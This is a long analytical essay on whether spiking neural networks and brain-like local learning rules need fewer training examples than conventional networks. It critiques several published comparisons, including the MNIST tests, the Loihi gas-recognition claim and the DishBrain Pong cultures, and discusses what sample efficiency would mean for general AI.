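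The SNN did better every time, by about four percentage points with 10, 50 or 100 images and by less than two with 200. With 100 images, the SNN scored 75.44%. The conventional network scored 71.40% with 100 images and 79.77% with 200, so the SNN's score is 48% of the way between them. If accuracy rises evenly with each doubling of the data, the conventional network would need about 140 images (100 × 2^0.48) to match the SNN's score with 100, or 1.4 times as many.

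| Images | SNN | Conventional network | Images the conventional network would need to match the SNN | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.45% | 47.12% | 14 | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 72.88% | 68.72% | 113 | 2.3 times |
| 100 | 75.44% | 71.40% | 140 | 1.4 times |
| 200 | 81.45% | 79.77% | over 200 | see below |

The SNN's score with 200 images is higher than any the conventional network reached, so the same method doesn't work there. But the SNN would match the conventional network's 79.77% with about 165 images, so the conventional network needed 1.2 times as many.

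The largest saving, at 50 images, may be partly luck. The conventional network improved by only 2.7 points between 50 and 100 images, then by 8.4 points between 100 and 200. Learning doesn't usually speed up like that, so the network's score at 100 images may have come from an unlucky draw. If that score were 74.2%, halfway between the scores at 50 and 200, the saving would fall from 2.3 to 1.7 times at 50 images and from 1.4 to 1.2 times at 100.

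Dong and colleagues report one score for each sample size and no repeats. The test set is large enough that the random choice of test images would shift a score by only about 0.4 points, but the choice of training images and starting weights can shift it far more. *Deep Adversarial Belief Networks* (2019) trained a conventional network on small samples of MNIST, starting at 100 images, and repeated this 100 times. It describes the small-sample results as highly unstable. A four-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence, although the SNN did lead at all four sizes.

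### How good was the conventional network?

The bigger weakness is the baseline. Between its filters and its 6,400 units, the conventional network has at least 11 million weights, which it had to set from as few as ten images. Dong and colleagues mention no tuning and nothing to prevent overfitting, such as the heavy weight decay that helped so much in Kim and colleagues' experiments on language models. Other researchers have got much better results from about the same amount of data:

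| Learner | Labelled MNIST images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues' conventional network | 100 | 71.4% |
| Dong and colleagues' SNN | 100 | 75.4% |
| *Deep Algorithms*, before any training | 100 | 77.4% |
| *CAFE*, ordinary convolutional network | 100 | 95.1% |
| *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations*, convolutional network | 300 | 92.8% |
| The same paper, fixed filters | 300 | 94.1% |

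The 95.1% comes from *CAFE* (2022), which is about compressing a large dataset into a few artificial images. As a simple baseline, *CAFE* trained a convolutional network on ten randomly chosen real images of each digit. The score varied by about 0.9 points between repeats. *M3D* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists the same score and variation, probably copied from *CAFE*, so it doesn't count as a second measurement.

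That network made about a fifth as many errors as the SNN when trained on the same number of images. It also matched Diehl and Cook's largest network, which had trained on 600 times as many images. The SNN's lead in the 2022 test therefore reflects the weakness of the conventional network used for comparison more than any advantage of STDP.

*Deep Algorithms* (2018) suggests why the SNN could still outperform the conventional network. It describes a non-spiking network whose starting weights come directly from ten examples of each digit. Without any training, it scored two points higher than the SNN. With so few images, storing typical examples and comparing new images to them works fairly well, and a competitive STDP network does something similar. The conventional network had to learn its features from scratch.

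Fixed features can also save data without using spikes. *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations* (2011) used untrained filters, chosen mathematically so that their output changes little when a digit shifts or bends slightly. With 300 training images, these filters gave an error of 5.93%, compared with 7.18% for a convolutional network that learned its own. With 1,000 images, the errors were 2.38% and 3.21%. The learned filters did better on the full training set, which fits the usual pattern that a good prior helps most when data is scarce.

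There is some evidence that learning without backpropagation can save data. *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019) compared two convolutional networks with HiGSFA, a non-spiking method that trains one layer at a time instead of sending errors back through the whole network. Each result combines 100 runs. HiGSFA beat both convolutional networks when trained on 50 or 200 images per digit. But the convolutional networks did better with 2,000 or more images per digit, and also with 5 or 10, where Dong and colleagues' SNN had its clearest leads.

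### Why local rules struggle in deep networks

One or two layers are enough for MNIST. Harder tasks need more layers, and a rule that uses only local signals then runs into the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each connection contributed to the final error.

Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 0.5, so the first unit outputs 0.5. A second weight then turns this into the network's answer.

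- In network A, the second weight is 2, so the answer is 1. The correct answer is 2, so the first weight should rise.
- In network B, the second weight is −2, so the answer is −1. The correct answer is 0, so the first weight should fall.

In both networks, the first connection has an input of 1 and an output of 0.5. A rule that uses only these two values has to make the same change in both networks, and that change will be wrong in one of them. Backpropagation gets both right because it multiplies the error by the second weight on the way back.

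Backpropagation is hard to do in a brain or on a neuromorphic chip. *Neuromorphic Deep Learning Machines* (Neftci, Augustine and colleagues, 2017) explains that the error would need a return path with exactly the same weights as the forward path, and the brain has no such two-way connections. The network would also have to alternate between forward and backward passes and carry the error with high precision.

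Without an error signal, STDP learns patterns that are common in the input, whether or not they help tell the classes apart. Diehl and Cook's network often mistook a 7 for a 9, and in many of these cases the only clear difference was a small gap between two strokes. The gap covers a few of the image's 784 pixels, and nothing in the rule makes those pixels more important than the rest.

Layers trained by STDP also work poorly together. Dong and colleagues found that a layer may send so few spikes that the next layer responds late, or so many that the next layer fires almost constantly. Adding thresholds that adapt to the strength of the input helped, but they say that extending their method to deep networks brings no significant improvement. Their network scored 42.36% on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, where guessing would give 10%. Stanojevic and colleagues' SNN, which used backpropagation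 and started from a network someone else had trained, scored 93.69%.

These failures are evidence against the sample efficiency of local rules, because the networks learn less from the same examples. In a list of MNIST results compiled by Rezghi Shirsavar and colleagues, the best network that combines STDP with a simple vote scores 95.07%, and the best that uses backpropagation scores 99.67%. Both had 60,000 training images available, but the STDP network makes about 15 times as many errors.

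Some STDP networks come much closer. One built by Rezghi Shirsavar and colleagues reached 99.42% after a single pass over the images. But its input filters are hand-designed, and a conventional classifier trained with labels makes the final decision. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (2012), the same kind of classifier reached 99.57% using only fixed filters. A high score from such a combination is therefore little evidence that STDP learned good features.

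### Updating after every example

Neftci and colleagues got around the credit assignment problem by sending each neuron in the middle layers a random mixture of the output errors, which works surprisingly well. Their spiking network reached its best accuracy in fewer passes over MNIST than conventional networks did.

They credit this largely to how often the weights change. Conventional networks usually train on batches, averaging the changes over many examples before applying them. With batches of 100, for instance, one pass over 60,000 images gives 600 updates. The spiking network changed its weights after every image, so the same pass gives 60,000.

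A conventional network can also update after each image. Developers mostly avoid this because graphics processors are fast only when they handle many examples at once. Neftci and colleagues didn't test a conventional network trained this way, so their experiment can't show whether spikes contributed to the speed.

All the networks had the same 60,000 images to learn from, so fewer passes did not mean fewer distinct examples. The spiking networks also ended up slightly less accurate. With 200 units in the middle layer, the error was 3.13% for the basic spiking network, 2.51% for a version that randomly dropped some spikes, and 1.81% for a conventional network trained by backpropagation.

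Fewer passes do mean fewer examples when a learner can't go back to old data. *Spiking Neural Networks and Online Learning* (Lobo, Del Ser and colleagues, 2019) describes such settings, in which examples arrive one at a time and the learner processes each once. For example, a sensor on a factory machine may produce too many readings to store. A network that needs ten passes would then need roughly ten times as many readings as one that needs a single pass. Lobo and colleagues note that standard deep learning makes several passes, and they see learning in one pass as an important area for research. For this kind of task, updating after every example could reduce the amount of data needed, whether or not the network uses spikes.

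### Spark and the cart-pole test

Franco and Gershenson, who reported the hunch that better plasticity would reduce the need for data, hope their Spark software will speed up research on continuous learning. They doubt that batch learning suits spiking networks, since animals don't seem to learn that way. They also speculate that spiking networks lack the right built-in wiring, in which case better learning rules alone would not be enough.

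Their demonstration uses cart-pole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole falls, the cart leaves the track, or 500 steps have passed. The network has two groups of neurons, one for each direction, and each group inhibits the other. It learns by a form of STDP in which a separate signal, based on how the episode ended, scales the changes in connection strength.

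Franco and Gershenson trained 25 copies for 1,000 episodes each. Sixteen reached a perfect score and became stable within about 40 to 80 episodes, three took more than 500, and six never became stable. They say older deep-learning methods may need 500 to 1,000 episodes and modern ones about 100 to 200. They suspect their method is the most sample-efficient so far on this problem.

The figure of 40 to 80 episodes leaves out the nine copies that didn't learn quickly. A fairer figure would include the episodes spent on failed attempts. Suppose an engineer gives up on any copy that hasn't succeeded after 80 episodes and starts again. Each success would come with 9/16 of a failure on average, which adds 45 episodes and brings the total to between 85 and 125. That is still slightly better than the modern methods, if those never fail. But episodes are a rough measure, because one can last from a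 few steps to 500.

The spiking network also had two advantages. Franco and Gershenson designed the feedback signal by hand and sent it to the group of neurons whose action they wanted to suppress, along with a weak opposite signal to the other group. An ordinary agent learns only that the episode ended badly and has to work out which pushes caused the failure. The two opposing groups are another useful prior for a task with two opposite actions. However, the network got feedback only at the end of each episode, which makes learning harder.

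Testing whether the spikes or the plasticity rule made the difference would require giving a conventional agent the same two groups and the same targeted signal, and counting steps instead of episodes. Franco and Gershenson report no such comparison. Their network is also shallow, with the input going straight to the neurons that choose the action, so its success on cart-pole doesn't show that the rule could assign credit in a deep network.

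## Can spiking networks learn from one or a few examples?

*Engrams of Fast Learning* (Piette, Touboul and Venance, 2020) reports that most animal species can form a lasting memory after one brief event. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food, for example, may avoid that food for months. STDP doesn't easily explain such fast learning, because in experiments STDP changes a connection only after many repetitions.

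Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make SNNs learn quickly, and several networks can now learn a new task from one or a few examples. Most of them had already trained on many similar tasks, and a single "example" sometimes contains hundreds of measurements. Few of the experiments included a comparison with a conventional network that had the same prior training and the same examples.

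### Eligibility traces and e-prop

Feedback often arrives long after the activity that led to it. To account for the delay, a connection can keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of how much it recently influenced the receiving neuron. When the feedback arrives, the connections with the largest traces change the most. Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule because the change depends on the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and a further signal such as a reward. The rule used to learn cart-pole in Spark is an example.

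Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020), in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons*, worked out what the trace and the signal should be if the rule is to imitate gradient descent. Their method, e-prop, is for recurrent networks, in which neurons connect in loops. It starts from an exact formula:

slope of the error with respect to a weight = sum over all time steps of L(t) × e(t)

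Here e(t) is the connection's eligibility trace, and L(t) is the learning signal, which measures how the error would change if the receiving neuron's output changed at that moment. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the trace is a decaying sum of the connection's past pulses, multiplied by the surrogate slope of the spike.

Suppose a neuron has a leak factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1. At step 5 its voltage is 0.95, so it stays silent when it should have fired. The surrogate slope from the earlier example is 0.98 at this voltage. With a learning signal of −1 and a step size of 0.1, its three connections change as follows:

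| Last pulse | Share remaining at step 5 | Eligibility trace | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| step 4 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The same pulses would now bring the voltage to 1.07, and the neuron would fire. Each connection needed only its own trace and the signal to its neuron, so the network didn't have to store its past activity.

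The learning signal also helps with credit assignment. Bellec and colleagues calculate it for each neuron by multiplying the output error by the weight between that neuron and the output, so two neurons with identical activity can receive opposite signals. In some of their tests, replacing these weights with fixed random ones works about as well. The signal is an approximation because e-prop ignores how a spike can affect later error by making other neurons fire.

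One of their tests simulates a rodent that runs along a corridor, passes cues on its left and right, and must then turn towards the side that had more. The cues come in roughly the first second of a 2.25-second trial, but the learning signal arrives only in the last 150 milliseconds. By then an ordinary neuron's voltage has leaked away. Bellec and colleagues therefore gave some neurons a threshold that rises after each spike and slowly falls back. If the threshold loses 5% of its remaining rise every 100 milliseconds, for instance, about 60% of the rise is left after a second.

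With these neurons, e-prop learned the task, though it took somewhat longer than backpropagation through time, the standard method, which works backwards through every stored time step. Bellec and colleagues say that e-prop generally learns more slowly. But it needs less memory and can run while the network is active, which matters on a neuromorphic chip.

They also trained spiking agents to play the video games Pong and Fishing Derby, with good scores in both. The agents learned from each frame as it appeared and never reused old ones. This makes learning easier to run on a chip, but replaying old experience is one of the main reasons agents like EfficientZero V2 need less data.

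E-prop doesn't depend on spikes, either. Bellec and colleagues also used it successfully on LSTM networks, a conventional recurrent design with built-in memory. According to *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026), Murray independently proposed an equivalent rule for networks whose units output real numbers rather than spikes.

### Learning to learn

Most of the one-shot results come from learning to learn, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can later pick up a new one quickly. In the outer loop, gradient descent adjusts the weights across these tasks. In the inner loop, the network gets a few examples of one task and is tested on more examples of it. The weights may stay fixed during the inner loop, and the network then holds what it has just learned in its activity, much as a language model does during in-context learning.

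An SNN needs somewhere to hold this information. *Long short-term memory and learning-to-learn in networks of spiking neurons* (2018) introduced slowly changing thresholds that hold it, and Bellec and colleagues later used them for the same purpose with e-prop.

In *Fast learning without synaptic plasticity in spiking neural networks*, Subramoney, Bellec and colleagues (2024) show that a network of 100 spiking neurons can learn a curve from a few points. The curves were all sine waves of the same frequency, but they varied in height and starting position. For each point, the network saw a value of x, predicted y, and then received the correct y. After one point, its predicted curve was already quite close to the correct one. When four points happened to lie almost on a straight line, it still predicted a wave.

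The network had learned to expect waves by training on 250 million points. Its outer loop ran for 5,000 rounds, each with 100 curves of 500 points.

Subramoney and colleagues compared the network only with linear regression, which fits a straight line. The network's mean squared error was 0.20 and the line's was 4.03. But always guessing zero would give an error of about 4.25, so the line had learned almost nothing. A fairer comparison would be with a method that, like the network, uses the fact that the curves are waves of this frequency. Any such wave equals a × sin x + b × cos x, and almost any two points are enough to find a and b exactly. The SNN therefore learns this task quickly because of its prior.

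Spikes may even be a slight disadvantage here. Subramoney and colleagues note that conventional networks with continuous units tend to learn functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas an SNN can just as easily represent a function that jumps. The SNN had to learn smoothness from the earlier curves.

They also tested SNNs on three other tasks, again with fixed weights in the inner loop:

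| Task | What the network learned beforehand | What it got in the new task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict how a two-jointed arm moves | how arms of many lengths and masses move | part of one movement | adapted in about 0.6 seconds |
| Find a goal in an arena | the goal is always at the edge and stays in place | rewards and penalties during a two-second episode | about 27 points per episode |
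| Memorise three 25-bit patterns, then delete one | when to store, complete and delete patterns | one showing of each pattern | 97.3% of bits correct before the deletion, 77.5% after |

In the arm task, it is generous to count the single movement as one example. The network received a new reading every millisecond after a delay of 100 milliseconds, so it had about 500 readings by the time it adapted. In the memory task, guessing each bit would be right 50% of the time, and the network could carry out the steps only in the order it had practised.

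Subramoney and colleagues showed, as they intended, that a realistic SNN can learn this quickly. They acknowledge that LSTM networks could already do so. Their results don't include an LSTM network trained on the same tasks, so we can't tell from this work which kind of network needs less preparation or fewer new examples.

In 2020 Franz Scherr, Christoph Stöckl and Wolfgang Maass used learning to learn with weights that do change in the inner loop. A second spiking network produced the learning signals for e-prop, and they trained it in the outer loop so that the first network could learn from one example. *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* applies this method, called natural e-prop, to one-shot learning of robot-arm movements on experimental hardware. Here too, the one-shot learning follows long training on other movements.

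In *SpikePropamine*, Schmidgall, Ashkanazy and colleagues (2021) used gradient descent to learn the plasticity rules of SNNs. Their networks solved timing tasks that SNNs without plasticity couldn't. This supports the idea that better plasticity helps SNNs, but conventional networks could also learn their own plasticity rules.

### Few-example tests with images and gestures

The best-known test of learning from few images is Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. In a common version, a network gets one drawing of each of five new characters and then has to classify further drawings of them, a task where random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

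Conventional networks have done this almost perfectly for years. In 2017 Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced MAML, which searches for starting weights that let a network learn a new task in a few steps of gradient descent. It scored 98.7% on this version of Omniglot after training on 24,000 drawings of 1,200 other characters, plus rotated copies. An SNN with the same prior training could raise the score by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the test is too easy to reveal much of an advantage.

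Data from event-based cameras should suit SNNs better. In 2022 Kenneth Stewart and Emre Neftci used surrogate gradients to apply MAML to SNNs, and tested them on event recordings of handwritten digits and American Sign Language signs. They combined the recordings in pairs to create many more classes, trained the networks on some of these classes, then gave them a few examples of new ones. The SNNs did about as well as conventional networks trained with MAML on the same data.

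This comparison was nearly matched and used a type of data that should favour SNNs, but the SNNs did not clearly need fewer examples than conventional networks. They can adapt just as quickly, though, which is useful to engineers who want to run them on low-power chips.

Stewart and colleagues showed in 2020 that Intel's Loihi chip could learn new gestures from a few recordings, including gestures people made live in front of the camera. Most of the learning had happened beforehand, when the network trained on other gestures. Reusing trained layers in this way is also standard practice with conventional networks.

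### Storing a memory in one shot

The brain has a form of plasticity that works after one event, without practice on similar tasks. Neuroscientists discovered it in the hippocampus, the brain's fast memory system. It links events that are seconds apart, whereas STDP works over milliseconds. It is called behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity because many actions also take seconds.

*Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* describes how it happens in a mouse exploring a new place:

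1. As the mouse moves, different cells in one part of the hippocampus fire at different locations.
2. A cell in the next part undergoes a plateau potential, a long surge in voltage that input from another brain area can trigger.
3. Connections from location cells that were active within a few seconds of the surge change in strength.
4. From then on, the receiving cell fires when the mouse returns to that location.

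*The calcitron* reports that if a second surge occurs at a nearby location, the cell's preferred location moves there, overwriting the earlier memory. The paper's simplified version of the rule strengthens every connection that was active during a surge and weakens all the others.

That is enough to store an item and retrieve it from an incomplete cue. Suppose a memory neuron has 1,000 inputs, and a particular photograph activates 100 of them. After one surge, those 100 connections have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. If half the photograph is later covered, the neuron still receives about 50 pulses. An unrelated photograph that activates 100 random inputs delivers only about 10, because the other 90 or so arrive on connections with a weight of 0. With a threshold of 30, the neuron responds to the half-covered photograph but not to the unrelated one.

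Wu and Maass (2025), in *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, show that a network whose connections are either on or off can serve as a powerful memory of this type. Such connections would also be easy to build into a chip.

Storing an item is much easier than generalising from it. A new photograph of the same person, taken from the side, might activate only 15 of the 100 stored inputs, so the neuron would miss it. One example is also consistent with many rules. Even with a perfect memory of the moment, a child who hears "zebra" at the zoo needs a prior or more examples to work out whether the word means that animal, all striped things or anything behind a fence.

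Behavioural-timescale plasticity may even work against generalisation. Wu and Maass found that their model makes the stored traces of similar items less alike, as human memory seems to do. An event can weaken connections that an earlier one strengthened, so two similar items lose some of the connections they share. This helps with remembering where you parked today rather than yesterday, but to learn what all zebras have in common, a network needs to find and strengthen the shared part.

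One-shot storage isn't an advantage over conventional computers, which can save a photograph in one shot. The later replay of stored memories to the cortex probably matters more for generalising. A model of storage alone can't show how many events the cortex would need for that.

### An electronic nose on Intel's Loihi chip

The difference between storing and generalising is central to a dispute over a striking claim about SNNs. In 2020 Nabil Imam of Intel and Thomas Cleland of Cornell University described a spiking circuit on Loihi that learned to recognise ten gases from one sample of each. When Intel publicised the result, it claimed that a conventional deep network needed 3,000 times as many samples of each gas to reach the same accuracy.

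Imam and Cleland modelled their circuit on the olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells. The data came from 72 chemical sensors in a wind tunnel. A stronger reading produces an earlier spike in one group of neurons, and a second group learns, through a form of STDP, which combinations of readings belong to each gas. When the circuit later receives a damaged sample, the second group inhibits the first and shifts its spikes towards the stored pattern over several cycles.

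Imam and Cleland tested the circuit on the samples it had learned, after replacing many of the readings with random values. The circuit usually identified the right gas, but it didn't have to recognise a new sample of the same gas.

Nik Dennler, André van Schaik and Michael Schmuker repeated parts of the study and published a critique in 2024. They found that the circuit had trouble recognising other recordings of the gases it had learned. They also showed that a hash table, a basic way to look up stored entries, could do the original task at least as accurately and as quickly.

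A rough calculation shows why simple look-up works. Suppose each of the 72 readings can take 16 values, and noise replaces 60% of them at random. About 29 readings survive, and roughly three of the random ones match the stored sample by chance. The damaged sample then matches the correct stored sample in about 32 places, compared with four or five for an unrelated one. But if the gas is slightly stronger the next day and every reading rises by one level, the new sample may not match the correct one anywhere.

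Dennler and colleagues also criticised the data. The sensors' responses drifted over time, and the gases had not been recorded in random order, so a program could partly identify a gas from when it was recorded. This makes the dataset a poor test of smell recognition for any method.

The claimed 3,000-fold saving is therefore not good evidence that SNNs generalise from fewer examples. The circuit's design already suits restoring a stored pattern, while a general-purpose network has to use examples to learn that some readings are noise. The hash table, which has no spikes, also needs only one sample of each gas.

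### Living neurons that play Pong

Living neurons use spikes, and some experiments compare them directly with conventional learners. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025) tested DishBrain, a system in which brain cells grow on an electrode-covered chip. Each culture started with about a million cells, either from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells. The cells played a simplified version of Pong with one paddle and no opponent.

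Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, its distance. Activity in other areas of the chip moved the paddle up or down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered a brief, regular burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses and then a four-second rest. This feedback was based on the theory that neurons change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable.

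Each session lasted 20 minutes, long enough for about 70 rallies. The comparison covered 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. Khajehnejad and colleagues also trained three conventional learning agents, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 70 rallies per run, using 150 sets of random starting weights for each agent.

Both types of culture had longer average rallies than any of the three agents. Their average rallies also got significantly longer between the first five minutes and the last fifteen, while the agents' did not. A2C did achieve significantly more long rallies in two of the three versions of the test. Changing the agents' step size and other settings didn't alter the overall result.

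This looks like good evidence that the cells learn from fewer examples, but the agents received different information:

| Learner | Information about the game |
|---|---|
| Cultures | the ball's distance, and its height relative to the paddle |
| Agents, image version | the difference between the last two 40 × 40-pixel images |
| Agents, position version | how far the ball and paddle had moved since the last frame |
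| Agents, ball version | the ball's distance, and its height in the playing area |

The cultures' input nearly determines the correct move, since the paddle only has to move towards the ball. In the ball version, by contrast, the agent's input doesn't include the paddle's position. If the ball is in the third of eight bands, the paddle should move one way from the first band and the other way from the sixth, but the input is the same in both cases. In the position version, as Khajehnejad and colleagues describe it, the input includes how the ball and paddle are moving but not where they are.

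The image version does show where moving objects are. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the study, reports that the agents came closest to the cultures in that version. But the agents had to learn to find the ball among 1,600 pixels, starting from random weights. None of the three versions gave an agent the simple relative position that the cultures received.

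The study also can't show that cells beat the best conventional methods, because it compared them with DQN, A2C and PPO, which date from 2015 to 2017. Other conventional agents need far less experience. The 2024 version acknowledges that agents with a world model may be more sample-efficient and leaves them for future work.

The cultures also played badly by ordinary standards. A rally of only three hits counted as long. When the image-based agents trained for tens of thousands of rallies, all three overtook the cultures. As with Learners A and B, which learner wins depends on the target level of skill. The cells reached a low level sooner, but the experiment doesn't show that they could reach a high one.

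The cultures' prior learning is harder to judge. All the sessions came from only 24 cultures, so each culture played about ten times or more, whereas every agent started from scratch. The extra practice may not have helped the cells much, because Brett Kagan and colleagues, who introduced DishBrain in 2022, found no robust improvement from one session to the next. *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, a review of such experiments, mentions later work in which repeated training did improve cultures' ability to tell patterns apart.

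Several of the study's researchers worked for Cortical Labs, the company behind DishBrain, and Kagan owns shares in it. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason to want an independent laboratory to repeat them with better-matched agents.

Even if the cultures won a fair comparison, that would not show that spikes were responsible. Living neurons also have dendrites, chemical signals and connections that grow and disappear, all of which ordinary SNNs lack. Khajehnejad and colleagues also tested a software agent based on active inference, a theory in which a learner acts to make its input more predictable, and found that it learned faster than the other agents. If active inference partly explains the cells' performance, engineers could copy it without spikes.

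## Would learning from little data remove a main obstacle to general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can, including work it has never done before. Spiking has not clearly reduced the data a learner needs, but some other method still might. How much that would matter for AGI depends on whether the machine must learn new skills as quickly as people do or developers can train it beforehand on nearly everything it must do.

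### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns instead of by what it can already do. A chess program may play brilliantly because programmers gave it good rules or because it practised for millions of games, and neither makes it quick to learn anything else. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

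intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

The difficulty increases the more a task differs from anything in the learner's training. Experience includes only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so looking at the same bedroom wall for another evening adds almost nothing to it.

Suppose the difficulty of a task is 1. A novice who starts with 2 units of relevant knowledge and needs 8 units of experience to master the task scores 1/10. An expert who starts with 8 units of knowledge and needs 2 units of experience also scores 1/10. The expert needed a quarter as much experience only because the expert already knew more. A novice who starts with 2 units of knowledge and needs only 2 units of experience scores 1/4. Pretraining can likewise give a model knowledge that reduces the experience it needs, without making it any better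 at learning in Chollet's sense.

By Chollet's definition, a system that needs less data than another with the same priors is more intelligent, so better sample efficiency would be progress towards general intelligence. But this follows from the definition, and isn't evidence that a machine has to learn efficiently to do people's jobs or make scientific discoveries.

### Where data is scarce

A more practical argument is that data will run out. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public, human-written text good enough for training. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

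Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the middle estimate of 300 trillion. If pretraining computation grows fourfold each year and developers divide the growth evenly between model size and data, the amount of training text doubles each year. Starting from Scout's release in April 2025, developers would reach 300 trillion tokens in early 2028. Repeating the text several times wouldn't delay that date by much, because the estimate already allows for repetition.

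However, running out of text in general may be a smaller problem than it seems. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the data term in the loss is about 0.022 at 40 trillion tokens and 0.011 at 300 trillion. A learner ten times as sample-efficient would get as much from 300 trillion tokens as today's models would from 3,000 trillion, which would lower the term only to about 0.005. These figures extrapolate far beyond the runs used to fit the formula, and small differences in loss can matter. Still, the figures suggest that better sample efficiency would help less with web text as a whole than in subjects where data has always been scarce.

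Robotics is one of these. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours, so the robots' bodies are capable of a lot of useful work. Yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots to do complex, open-ended tasks on their own. The human operator has decades of experience with objects, but the source of the skill doesn't matter to an employer who wants the work done.

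Real robots also produce data slowly. A thousand robots working eight hours a day record about 2.9 million hours a year. If a skill takes 10 million hours of practice, they need almost three and a half years to learn it. If they were ten times as sample-efficient, they would need about four months. Practice in simulation can help, as it does for driverless cars, but only if the simulator models the relevant physics accurately.

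In experimental science, a single training example may require a drug trial or a battery ageing test, which can take months or years. More computation can help a scientist choose the next experiment, but it can't make the battery age faster. A laboratory that can run only 200 such tests needs a learning method that generalises from 200 results.

Learning on the job poses a similar problem in office work. A new employee who formats a report incorrectly may need only one correction and will remember it next month. A language model can follow the same correction within a conversation, but loses it afterwards unless someone saves it in a note for next time. Notes work for formatting rules but are less useful for skills that take months to develop, such as judging which customers are likely to pay late.

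According to Patel, developers teach models professional skills by collecting enormous numbers of examples. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. He mentions job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. A person who has been to school doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn that, so he thinks models still learn inefficiently even after pretraining has given them a broad education.

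Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, doesn't remove the need for these experts. In the version developers use most for mathematics and programming, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will get about ten successes in a thousand attempts, but one that succeeds once in a million has only a 0.1% chance of getting any. Training on expert examples first makes successes frequent enough for the model to learn from them.

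### Flapping Airplanes' bet

Investors have put large sums behind the view that data is the main obstacle. Flapping Airplanes, a research company in San Francisco, raised $180 million in January 2026 to build systems that learn more as people do. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more sample-efficient than current models. The founders are considering new loss functions and perhaps replacing gradient descent. Core Automation, a competitor founded by former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has the more modest aim of using 100 times less data.

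Flapping Airplanes' estimate is close to the ratio of words a large model reads to words a child hears. As explained earlier, that ratio mostly reflects how much more the model learns, and the gap nearly disappears for basic grammar. A method that fully matched human learning might therefore reduce the data needed for any particular skill by far less than a factor of 100,000.

In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, David Cahn explains why Sequoia Capital invested in the company. He says that developers have used up the only internet there is, and that data now limits progress more than computation does. The claim that they have used it up is premature if the middle estimate of 300 trillion tokens is right. Cahn also presents the company as an example of research that may take five to ten years and should include many bets with a low chance of success, so he doesn't treat a breakthrough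 as likely to come soon, even though his account is favourable.

News came on 21 October 2026 that the AI lab Flapping Airplanes had raised another $1 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Its valuation had quadrupled since January, but it had no product on sale. Much of the technical work its founders described concerned computation rather than data. They had been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, and said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be very valuable. UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation* describes this software as a way to keep a chip busy by running training and other jobs at the same time. The software may well make money, but it doesn't reduce the number of examples a network needs.

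One of the founders, Asher Spector, has said that a model a million times more sample-efficient would be about a million times easier to deploy in the economy. It's hard to see why the two would rise in proportion. A model that learned a company's procedures from ten examples would be easier to introduce than one that needed ten million, but the company would still have to pay to run it, check its work and decide what to let it do.

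### One model, many copies

One argument against treating data as a main obstacle is that developers can copy a trained model, which they can't do with a trained person.

Suppose a person needs 1,000 practice tasks to learn bookkeeping and a model needs 10 million. If 100,000 people learn bookkeeping, they work through 100 million tasks in total. The developer trains the model once, on 10 million tasks, and then runs 100,000 copies, so the model needs a tenth as much practice overall. If a model needs 10,000 times as much practice as a person, it still needs less in total for any skill that more than 10,000 people learn.

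Patel makes the same point about cost. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer, because that person could work on only one project at a time. But a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. He takes the AI companies' rapidly growing revenue as a sign that this approach is already very valuable.

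For work that few people do, the model would need more practice than all the workers combined. If 20 employees know how to run a particular factory's machines, they needed 20,000 practice tasks in total to learn, while the model would still need 10 million. The factory may never produce that many examples, or its machines might change before it does.

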